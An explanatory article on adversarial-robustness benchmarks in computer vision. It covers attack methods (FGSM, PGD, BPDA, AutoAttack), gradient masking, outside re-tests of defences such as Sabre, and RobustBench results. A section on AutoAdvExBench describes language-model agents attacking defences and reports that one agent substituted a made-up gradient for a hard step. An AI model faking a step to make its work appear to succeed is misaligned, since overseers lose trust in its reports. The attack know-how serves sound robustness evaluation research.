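# Adversarial-robustness benchmarks, publication counts and real progress in computer vision

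## What do benchmark scores and paper counts claim to measure?

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images. Its tasks include naming the object in a photograph, finding pedestrians in a video frame and outlining a tumour on a scan. Since about 2012 most of the work has relied on deep learning, in which a neural network, a program built from many layers of simple arithmetic, adjusts millions of internal numbers until its outputs match a set of worked examples. People usually judge how fast the field is moving by counting papers or by looking at scores on benchmarks, which are shared tests that researchers use to compare their models. Both numbers are easy to collect and plot, but it is harder to say what they measure.

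### Classifiers and their test sets

Classification has the best-known series of scores of any vision task. An image classifier assigns each image a label from a fixed list. Its developers divide a collection of images that people have already labelled into a training set and a test set. The network learns only from the training set, and the developers report the share of test images it labels correctly. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the rule as letting developers do anything with the training set and ranking models by their results on the test set.

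CIFAR-10, which dates from 2009, is the small benchmark that takes little compute. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images. The test set has 10,000, a thousand per class, so one percentage point of accuracy is a hundred images and blind guessing scores about 10%. The network receives each image as 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The images were drawn from Tiny Images, a much larger web collection that is no longer in circulation because, as UC Irvine ML Repository's *CIFAR-10* notes, images from the web can contain sensitive information.

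ImageNet contains 14,197,122 labelled images in 21,841 categories, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues' *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). ImageNet scores, however, usually refer to a subset that the organisers fixed for a yearly competition. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images for checking a model during development, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. The competition's headline figure was top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is missing from the model's five best guesses. The winner's error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won, and then to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which tabulates these figures, calls them "a fair proxy for the field's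 progress" and puts a trained human's error on the same task at about 5%.

Of the proxy's 1,000 classes, 120 are dog breeds, which the organisers included to test fine distinctions. A fair part of the score therefore depends on telling similar breeds apart, such as one spaniel from another. Few people can do this, which presumably explains some of the winning models' margin over the human.

### Adversarial examples

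In December 2013, while that error rate was still falling, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make the deep networks then winning vision contests fail on almost any image. They named the altered images adversarial examples, meaning inputs that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets them wrong. Earlier work on inputs designed to fool learning systems goes back at least to 2004, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

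Szegedy and colleagues kept the network fixed and adjusted the image, the reverse of training, which adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors on fixed images. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network assign l to x + r, while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an approximation. On every network they studied, it produced a misclassified, visually near-identical version of every image they tried. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labels a whole column of unrelated altered photographs "ostrich".

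Random noise is much less effective than crafted changes at causing errors. On images of handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hardly readable still left accuracy at 51%, while crafted changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. The crafted images also fooled other networks, though less often. A network trained on a different half of the data got 5.9% of them wrong, and 43% when Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes by more than half. Random noise of that enlarged size caused errors on 2.7%.

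Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the large effect of tiny image changes to the networks' linear behaviour. If a score is a weighted sum of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, an attacker can raise it by moving each value by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative. The total shift is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, whereas random moves mostly cancel. If the weights are all of equal size, the coordinated shift is about 55 times the typical random one (the square root of 3,072). Goodfellow and colleagues also added such images, with their correct labels, to the training process so that the model would learn to resist them. This method, called adversarial training, also lowered the error on ordinary test images in their digit experiments.

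A claim that a model resists attack means little unless it specifies the attack. A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows, and may change. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. Results from different threat models are also not comparable. For example, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that success rates for backdoors planted during training and for disruptive patches stuck onto a scene measure different risks.

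For image classifiers, the main rule is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make to an image. Under the most common version, the ℓ∞ rule, ε limits how far each pixel value can move. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so on CIFAR-10 the attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to eight steps. The attacker also knows everything about the model.

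Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the permitted limit on image changes. If a model classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and an attacker finds permitted changes that make it misclassify 3,000 of those, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 60%.

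Ideally, an image would count as safe only if the model classified every permitted version of it correctly. But even in whole steps, one CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, a number nearly 3,800 digits long. Researchers therefore search for errors with attacks and report the model's accuracy against the strongest attack tried, which is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. A weak attack overstates the model's robustness. So does gradient masking, where a defence hides the signal that attacks follow but leaves the model as easy to fool as before. The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, which researchers design for a particular defence. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built, ranks models mainly with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack and adds adaptive results where they are available.

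### From preprint to accepted paper

A paper count depends on which papers are included. A deep-learning paper often appears first as a preprint, which its authors post publicly before or without peer review, usually on arXiv. Moderators at arXiv check that a submission is scholarly and on topic, but they do not referee it. The authors may also submit the paper to one of the large annual conferences. The organisers reject submissions that break the rules (a desk rejection), reviewers assess the rest, some authors withdraw, and the programme committee accepts or rejects what remains. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, set 6 May as the paper deadline for its 2026 meeting and 24 September as the decision date.

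The number of papers varies widely with the stage at which they are counted. ICLR (2026), another large conference, received 19,525 valid submissions. Organisers desk-rejected 779, authors withdrew 5,042, and 13,763 received a decision, of which 5,355 were accepted. The official acceptance rate of 27.4% is a share of all valid submissions; as a share of papers with a decision, it would be 38.9%. The figures also don't quite match. The desk rejections, withdrawals and decisions add up to 59 more than the valid submissions, and the fact sheet from ICLR (2026) gives 5,357 acceptances instead of 5,355.

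Adding conferences' submission counts together can count the same manuscript more than once, since authors commonly revise a rejected paper and submit it to the next conference. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 valid submissions and 5,290 acceptances for the main track alone. That brings the total for the two conferences to 41,100 submissions, but the number of distinct manuscripts is smaller and unknown.

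Preprint counts don't depend on peer review, but they have other complications. arXiv's help page *Availability of submissions* explains that a paper's identifier is dated by the month of first announcement, and that announcements mix new papers with replacements and cross-listings. According to The Decoder, arXiv's computer-science section now takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them, because it was receiving so many, a lot of them AI-generated. Preprint counts could therefore fall after such a change even if researchers did just as much work. The same work can also appear twice, in different years. For example, the discovery of adversarial examples is both a 2013 preprint and an ICLR paper by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2014).

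Bibliometric indicators are numbers computed from publications, such as paper counts and citation counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) provides one widely used set, which counts English-language works in the OpenAlex database that an automatic classifier labels as AI. By that count, the number of AI works published each year more than doubled between 2013 and 2024. Stanford HAI cautions that volume does not measure quality. It adds that its split between preprints and conference papers may lag for the latest year, because papers often reach a repository before they have a venue.

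### Effort, score, capability and use

People discussing "progress" in vision tend to conflate four quantities. Research effort is the labour, money and computing put into research, and papers are one sign of it. A benchmark score is a model's result on one fixed test. Capability is what the model can do across the full range of images the task covers, including those that no test contains. Deployed capability is what a system achieves in use, with real users, data and costs.

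Research effort, benchmark scores, model capability and practical benefit can each increase without the next, as a hypothetical example shows. Several groups are working on telling poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, and they share a public test set of 1,000 photographs. In the first year they write forty papers instead of ten, but the best accuracy stays at 90%. The next year one group tries hundreds of variants of its model on the same photographs, keeps the one that scores highest and reports 93%, but on new photographs it makes as many mistakes as the old model. Then another model is built that is more accurate on new photographs too. It is too large to run offline on a phone, so a foraging app used in forests with no signal keeps the old model, and its users pick the wrong mushrooms as often as before.

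Psychologists recognized the gap between a score and what it is meant to measure long before anyone tested neural networks. Construct validity is how well a measure captures what people take it to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 account of the idea and argues that AI benchmarks, unlike rulers or scales, measure abstract qualities only indirectly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides construct validity into parts, including whether a test covers all the important aspects of what it measures and whether its results bear on real settings and future performance. A vision benchmark can easily fall short on the second. Its training and test images often come from the same collection process, so it may not measure how well a model handles distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it meets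 later.

Such failures are fairly common where people have looked for them, mostly in language-model benchmarks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 of these benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found a social-bias test that ranked models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests.

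*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the limits of benchmarking lie in the inferences people draw from scores, and that stronger inferences need more support. The claim that a model labels 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly needs hardly any support, while the claim that it can recognise cats needs some reason to think that the thousand tiny cat pictures in that test set resemble the cat pictures it will be used on.

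Competition adds a further worry, known as Goodhart's law. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* gives Strathern's 1997 wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Scores and paper counts are both targets, since a better score helps a paper get published and publications help researchers get hired. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, which exceeds the number of images in its test set. But the law describes only a tendency, and its effect on vision has been weaker than one might expect. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, although their accuracy figures do not carry over between datasets.

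Robust accuracy may measure progress, because it reflects a difference from human vision that clean accuracy misses. Classifiers that beat people on ordinary photographs can drop to the level of random guessing under attack, while people mostly do not. Carlini and colleagues therefore call robustness "a measure of progress in machine learning that is orthogonal to performance". But a budget of eight steps per pixel value covers only a small part of what can go wrong with an image, and Croce and colleagues describe resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient.

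The other question is whether robust accuracy has risen with the number of papers. In a version of their paper revised in 2021 or later, Croce and colleagues reported more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and said it was often unclear which of the proposed defences worked at all. The number of papers can grow for years without models becoming any harder to fool. Finding out whether that happened here first requires a reliable measure of robust accuracy.

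## How is robust accuracy measured, and when can the number be trusted?

A robust-accuracy figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it. Independent re-tests have lowered many published figures, in one case from 64% to zero.

### Attacking a model step by step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

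min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image and y is its correct label. θ is the set of numbers in the network that training adjusts. L is the loss, which grows as the network gives the correct label less probability. δ is the change the attacker adds to the image, and S is the set of permitted changes (under the ℓ∞ rule, every δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε). E is the average over all the labeled images the task might produce.

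The inner part of the formula describes the attacker, who looks for the permitted change to each image that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part describes the developer, who looks for the θ that makes the average of those worst losses as small as possible. Adversarial training alternates between the two. It attacks the current batch of training images, adjusts θ to classify the attacked versions correctly, and moves on to the next batch. If the average worst-case loss were almost zero, hardly any permitted change would fool the model, whichever attack produced it.

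Finding the inner maximum exactly is computationally intractable in general, even for a network with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note. Attackers approximate it using the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value rose slightly. The calculation used to train a network also produces this list quickly.

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It takes one step:

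x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves each pixel value by the full ε in that direction.

For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the best possible attack, because it moves every pixel value as far as the budget ε allows in the harmful direction. Suppose a model computes the score w·x + b from the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and answers "cat" when the score is positive. Each weight in w is either 0.01 or −0.01. The attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which at ε = 8/255 is 8/255 × 30.72, or about 0.96. The drop is slightly smaller if some pixel values are too close to 0 or 1 to move the full distance. An image that scored 0.5 drops to −0.46 and is no longer classified as a cat. An image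 that scored 1.5 keeps at least 0.54, so no attack within the budget can change its classification. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, which FGSM raised to 99% at ε = 0.25.

Deep networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient at the original image can be a poor guide once the attacker has moved a full ε away. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed for speed, and that many small steps work better than one large one.

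Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the image in many small steps. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, computes the gradient there, and moves each pixel value by a small amount, say 2/255. If a value is now more than ε from the original, the attacker moves it back to the limit, which is the "projection". The attacker repeats this with a new gradient each time, often for a hundred steps or more. If ε is 8/255, a pixel value that began at 100 out of 255 can move between 92 and 108, and it may reverse direction as the gradient changes sign. Since a single run may find only a weak attack, attackers often restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

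To test how much PGD's starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of ten images, five from CIFAR-10 and five from the handwritten-digit set MNIST. The final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and therefore that a model trained to withstand PGD would withstand other such attacks. Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against PGD, and they published it and invited others to break it.

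### Upper and lower bounds

Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but certificates can provide a lower bound. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change to an image can alter the model's answer, like the calculation above for the image that scored 1.5. For a deep network, one method is to calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain every value the permitted inputs could produce. These ranges are usually too wide, so the proof fails on many images that are in fact safe. The lower bound is the share of images that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate.

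The lower bound from certification and the upper bound from attacks sometimes nearly meet. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked an MNIST model whose developers had certified 93.32% of the test images, and reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The true figure lies between those numbers, so only 64 of the 10,000 test images remain in doubt. This is about as precise as the measurement gets, on an easy dataset with a model trained to be certifiable. On CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets, certified models in 2020 were well behind adversarially trained ones. Certificates for models trained in other ways often badly understate robustness, so RobustBench leaves lower bounds out. Certificates also depend on the software that computes them. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a survey of evaluation research,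 cites work by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established verification programs.

For most models, then, the published figure is an upper bound with nothing underneath it.

### How a model can hide its gradient

PGD fails when the gradient it follows is useless, so a model can look robust even if it isn't. This problem is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause it, and a way around each.

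A defence may round the pixel values before classifying the image, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. The attacker can still run the image through the real defence but compute the gradient as if the rounding step were a smooth function, often one that leaves the image unchanged. Athalye and colleagues named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Another defence may resize or crop the image at random, so that each gradient reflects only one random choice. The attacker then averages the gradient over many such choices. A third may first run a long optimisation loop on the image, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. In that case, the attacker rewrites the problem in other variables to remove the loop from the calculation.

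Gradient masking can also happen by accident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a thousand changes none of its decisions, but it makes the probability of the correct label so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model with very large scores. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images and 79.67% under an improved form of PGD that used the usual loss, but other attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the scores by a constant made PGD much more effective.

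Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a gradient attack is failing: one-step attacks beat many-step ones; attacks that use only the model's outputs beat those that use its gradients; random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss; a larger perturbation budget doesn't make attacks more successful; or an unlimited budget doesn't bring accuracy to zero. These are warning signs because the gradient attack has more information than the alternatives and should do better. They warned that the list might not catch every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found that other researchers had begun using it as a sufficient test, and argued that a defence can pass all five checks even when its score is due to gradient masking.

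### What happened when outsiders re-tested the claims

Athalye and colleagues applied their techniques to all nine defences accepted at the ICLR conference in 2018 that claimed robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical proof of it. They tested each defence under the threat model its own paper had chosen. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Six of those broke completely, with accuracy between 0% and 9%, while the seventh, a defence for handwritten digits, kept 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version held up better, keeping 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so its published claim stood.

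A defence's reported robust accuracy can be wrong even when its developers tested it with an adaptive attack. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers included adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and got around all of them, cutting accuracy well below the published figures. In most cases the defended model was no more robust than a baseline without the defence. The researchers' attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. A common fault was that developers had taken an "adaptive" attack designed for an earlier defence and run it unchanged on their own. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of all thirteen defences; all but one group replied, and all who replied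 accepted the results.

All thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues selected failed, but this doesn't give a failure rate for the field, because they chose defences that illustrated different ideas and left out those they expected to fail in the same way as one already chosen. They reported every defence they selected, including the ones that turned out to fail alike. The nine defences from ICLR are closer to a complete sample, but only of one conference in one year.

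Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks with no settings for the user to adjust, and ran it on 49 deterministic and nine randomised models from recent conference papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all nine randomised models and 48 of the deterministic ones. The gap was more than ten percentage points for 13 deterministic models, and more than 30 for eight of those.

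AutoAttack lowered some models' robust accuracy far more than others'. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's results at the usual budget of 8/255, sixteen came within six points of their published figures, while the other nine lost more than eleven. Most developers had therefore measured slightly too high, which better-tuned attacks could fix, but a large minority had hardly measured robustness at all. These larger errors also made the ranking misleading, so a researcher who used it in early 2020 to find ideas to build on would have started with the wrong papers. The top two models had published robust accuracies of 68.7% and 66.9%, but under AutoAttack they fell to 36.45% and 26.93%, both well below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' model, which was three years old by then.

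### AutoAttack and the rules of RobustBench

Two of AutoAttack's four parts are versions of PGD that set their own step size. Ordinary PGD takes steps of a fixed length, and a poor choice of length can ruin the attack. AutoAttack's versions start with steps twice the size of the budget. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss or if progress has stalled, they halve the step size and return to the best point so far. The first version uses the standard loss. The second uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed to avoid the scaling problem. It divides the correct class's lead over a rival class by the spread among the top scores, so multiplying all the scores by a thousand doesn't change the loss. This version targets nine wrong labels in turn.

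The third part, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the model's answer, and succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per image, and keeps those that help the attack.

The four attacks run in sequence, each on the images that survived the ones before, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all of them. The attacks are deliberately varied, so that one can succeed where another fails. At its worst, PGD with the standard loss did 89 points worse than the best of the four on the same model, Square Attack 70 points worse and FAB 59. PGD with the new loss was never more than 12 points behind. Square Attack did poorly on most CIFAR-10 models but was the strongest of the four on nearly all the MNIST ones.

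Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. RobustBench made it the standard test, and according to *VanillaBench* (2026), RobustBench is still the most widely used standard benchmark of adversarial robustness. RobustBench's organisers, Croce and colleagues, accept an entry only if its developers have described the method in a public paper and shared the trained model, which they then test themselves. They will temporarily list a model based on its developers' own AutoAttack result, but they mark the figure as unverified and may remove it later.

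They also exclude three types of model: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimisation loop on each image before answering. These roughly match the three types of masking that Athalye and colleagues described. The exclusions make the scores comparable, but Croce and colleagues admit that they would also keep out a randomised defence that truly worked. They preferred this to including models that no standard test can measure, and given the record above it's hard to disagree. Defences based on diffusion models, which try to clean an image by adding noise and removing it again, are a later example of the difficulty. Talluri cites a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues in which the apparent robustness of these defences collapsed once the attackers computed the gradient correctly and sampled the randomness properly.

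The leaderboard still includes adaptive attacks through a separate column that lists the lowest accuracy anyone has reached with any attack. Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to lower that figure. AutoAttack also automatically checks for one of the five warning signs. It prints a warning when Square Attack, which runs last and uses no gradients, still removes more than 0.2 points of accuracy.

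The rule came from the case of a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes in the image then switch different parts of the network on and off, which makes the gradient useless. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, but Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop, which seemed odd. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. The standard test had shown that the original claim was inflated, but it still overestimated robust accuracy by more than a factor of two.

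### Sabre

By 2024, the warning signs, the guidelines and AutoAttack had all been public for at least four years. That May, Diallo and Patras published a defence called Sabre at IEEE S&P, a leading computer-security conference. Sabre filters noise out of an input before a network classifies it. They reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%. Carlini (2024) re-tested it in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*.

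Some of the published numbers could not have been right. Sabre supposedly kept about 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square. On a speech dataset, its accuracy was 84% with no attack and 96% under PGD. To show how visible these problems were, Carlini gave GPT-4 a standard evaluation checklist and a screenshot of the paper, and it identified both.

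A line of code in the evaluation caused this. It wrapped the filter in BPDA, which replaced a good gradient with a rough approximation, even though the filter was already smooth enough to attack directly. When Carlini removed the wrapper, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

Diallo and Patras accepted that result and released new code with a rounding step that the paper had not mentioned. They used a smooth substitute for rounding to preserve gradients, but its slope was negative almost everywhere, so an attacker who followed it moved away from the adversarial examples. Carlini called this "the single most extreme form of gradient masking" he had seen. He changed one more line, and the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model he had trained with the new code fell to 0%. A third release rounded values to eight levels with no smooth substitute, which made the gradient exactly zero and the apparent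 robust accuracy 90%. Carlini turned the rounding off during the attack, restored it for the final test, and got 0%. The fourth release had no rounding, and PGD raised accuracy to 100%. Carlini negated the step size to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell to 4%.

Diallo and Patras replied that they had understood "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. They also said that attacks without gradients were outside their threat model. Carlini answers convincingly that an attacker who can compute gradients is free to ignore them. Diallo and Patras attributed the higher accuracy under attack to Sabre filtering more strongly when it detects more noise. That could conceivably account for a small rise, but it doesn't explain the grey squares.

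Sabre is only one paper, and Carlini chose it because it looked wrong. But it shows that running the standard test is not enough, since Diallo and Patras included AutoAttack among their five attacks but ran it through their own faulty wrapper. RobustBench's organisers would have tested the model independently, which would have given them a better chance of noticing the fault, and they would have rejected the third release because its gradient was zero. The conference's reviewers had neither an independent test nor a rule against zero gradients, and according to Carlini they had accepted another defence with a visibly flawed evaluation the year before.

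### Can language models do the re-testing?

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and few researchers get credit for breaking a single defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate the work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do it.

Carlini and colleagues began with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to arXiv in the previous ten years and filtered them down to 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code would not run after a few hours' effort, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions, leaving only 46 papers. More than three quarters of these robustness claims are therefore hard for anyone to check, even with the code, though Carlini and colleagues note that this doesn't make the papers wrong.

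The 46 papers yielded 51 working implementations. Carlini and colleagues added 24 from a self-study course, which implements the same kinds of defence in short, tidy code for students. A language-model agent received each defence's code, the budget and 1,000 images, and had to return altered versions of the images. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered images fell below half its clean accuracy.

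Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises and 13% of the research implementations. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the research implementations (21%). In the version presented at ICML in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research implementations, and that their best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Talluri's 2026 survey still quotes the original scores. Much stronger models have come out since, so the 37% reflects only the agents available in mid-2025.

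Much of the gap between exercises and research code has little to do with attack design. Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned only 31 of the 51 research implementations into a function that takes an image and returns probabilities. It got a gradient from 22 of these, a working one-step attack on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. None of the models in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, because they kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. Gradient masking also defeated them. In one case, the agent replaced a troublesome step with a made-up gradient that was just the sum of the pixels.

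These breaks are also weaker evidence than a careful re-test. Carlini and colleagues may have run some defences with poor settings, and they warn against treating a success in the benchmark as a final judgement of a method. Still, the attempts cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence. If agents became reliable, leaderboard maintainers could have them run an adaptive attack on every new entry, and the claim that such attacks can't be automated would no longer hold.

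### How far a standard test helps

A standard test is most useful against careless evaluation, which was the most common problem in the re-tests. If someone other than the developer runs the same attack on every model, a result like the reported 68.7% that turned out to be 36.45% is unlikely to reach the top of a ranking.

But Goodhart's law applies to AutoAttack too. Developers who keep whichever design scores best may, without intending to cheat, end up with models that its four attacks happen to work poorly on. Talluri cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues which found that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings. Anyone who tunes those settings to maximise a score could end up choosing ones that mask gradients.

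If many models were being tuned to particular attacks, newer models would lose more accuracy than older ones under an attack they had not been tuned against, and the ranking would change. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, would still fool models on images where the gradient attacks had failed. Models would also improve under AutoAttack without improving under adaptive attacks.

The evidence from RobustBench's early years is mostly reassuring. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021, the lowest accuracy under any attack was within 0.06 points of the AutoAttack figure, while the models were at least 0.7 points apart. This was a fairly weak test, because the extra attack came from the models' own developers and was closely related to AutoAttack. On the much-attacked model from Mądry and colleagues, the best and second-best attacks differed by 0.03 points. At that time, Croce and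 colleagues had flagged one entry, k-Winners-Take-All, as potentially unreliable.

Some attacks are stronger than AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that builds its own combination of attacks from AutoAttack's components, replacing the four that Croce and Hein picked by hand. Talluri also mentions an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. How much this matters depends on the margin. If the attack lowered every model's robust accuracy by a tenth of a point, the leaderboard would hardly change, but a five-point loss concentrated in the newest models would be a serious sign of over-fitting.

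An AutoAttack figure is probably right to within a point or so for a deterministic, adversarially trained network whose weights are public, and differences of several points between such models are real. Most models at the top of the leaderboard are of this kind, and variants of Mądry and colleagues' method held the best places in 2021. But if a defence filters the image first, adds randomness or rounds its inputs, a high score is very little evidence of robustness until someone outside the project has made a serious attempt to break that particular design.

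## How much has robust accuracy improved, and at what cost?

On CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy confirmed by re-testing rose from 44% in 2017 to just under 74% in 2024. Nearly three quarters of that rise came by October 2020. Developers have since made smaller gains, mostly by using synthetic training images and a lot of computing power. Their robust models still make more mistakes on ordinary photographs than the best standard models.

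### The record on CIFAR-10

RobustBench lists 98 robust CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget. Its oldest entries predate AutoAttack but have scores under the same four attacks, so old and new models are comparable. The series starts with Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. TRADES followed two years later. It is a form of adversarial training that also penalises the model when its output on an attacked image differs from its output on the original. Teams led by Carmon, Gowal, Rebuffi, Wang and Peng then raised the record in turn, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) set the current one.

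Two later results have higher AutoAttack scores but don't hold first place. Amini and colleagues' MeanSparse did worse under a stronger attack. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that does not appear on the leaderboard.

| Year | Model | What was new | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest under any attack |
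|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | Training on PGD attacks | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | New training loss | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and colleagues | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | Larger network, tuned training | 91.10% | 65.88% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues | Better altered copies of training images | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
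| 2023 | Wang and colleagues | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Modified network design | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic images, better use of compute | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2024 | MeanSparse | Add-on to the Bartoldson model | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | Vision transformer, long training | 95.76% | 74.97% | not listed |

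An ordinary network on the same leaderboard scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack, so the biggest step was the one from nothing to 44%. The record then gained 21.8 points by October 2020 and another 7.8 by mid-2024. (TRADES had a very slightly easier test than most, at a budget of about 7.9/255.)

Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench, from 2023, has a robust accuracy of 42.66%. The best entry from October 2020 had 36.88%. Wu and colleagues report 44.07%, but this result is also not on the leaderboard.

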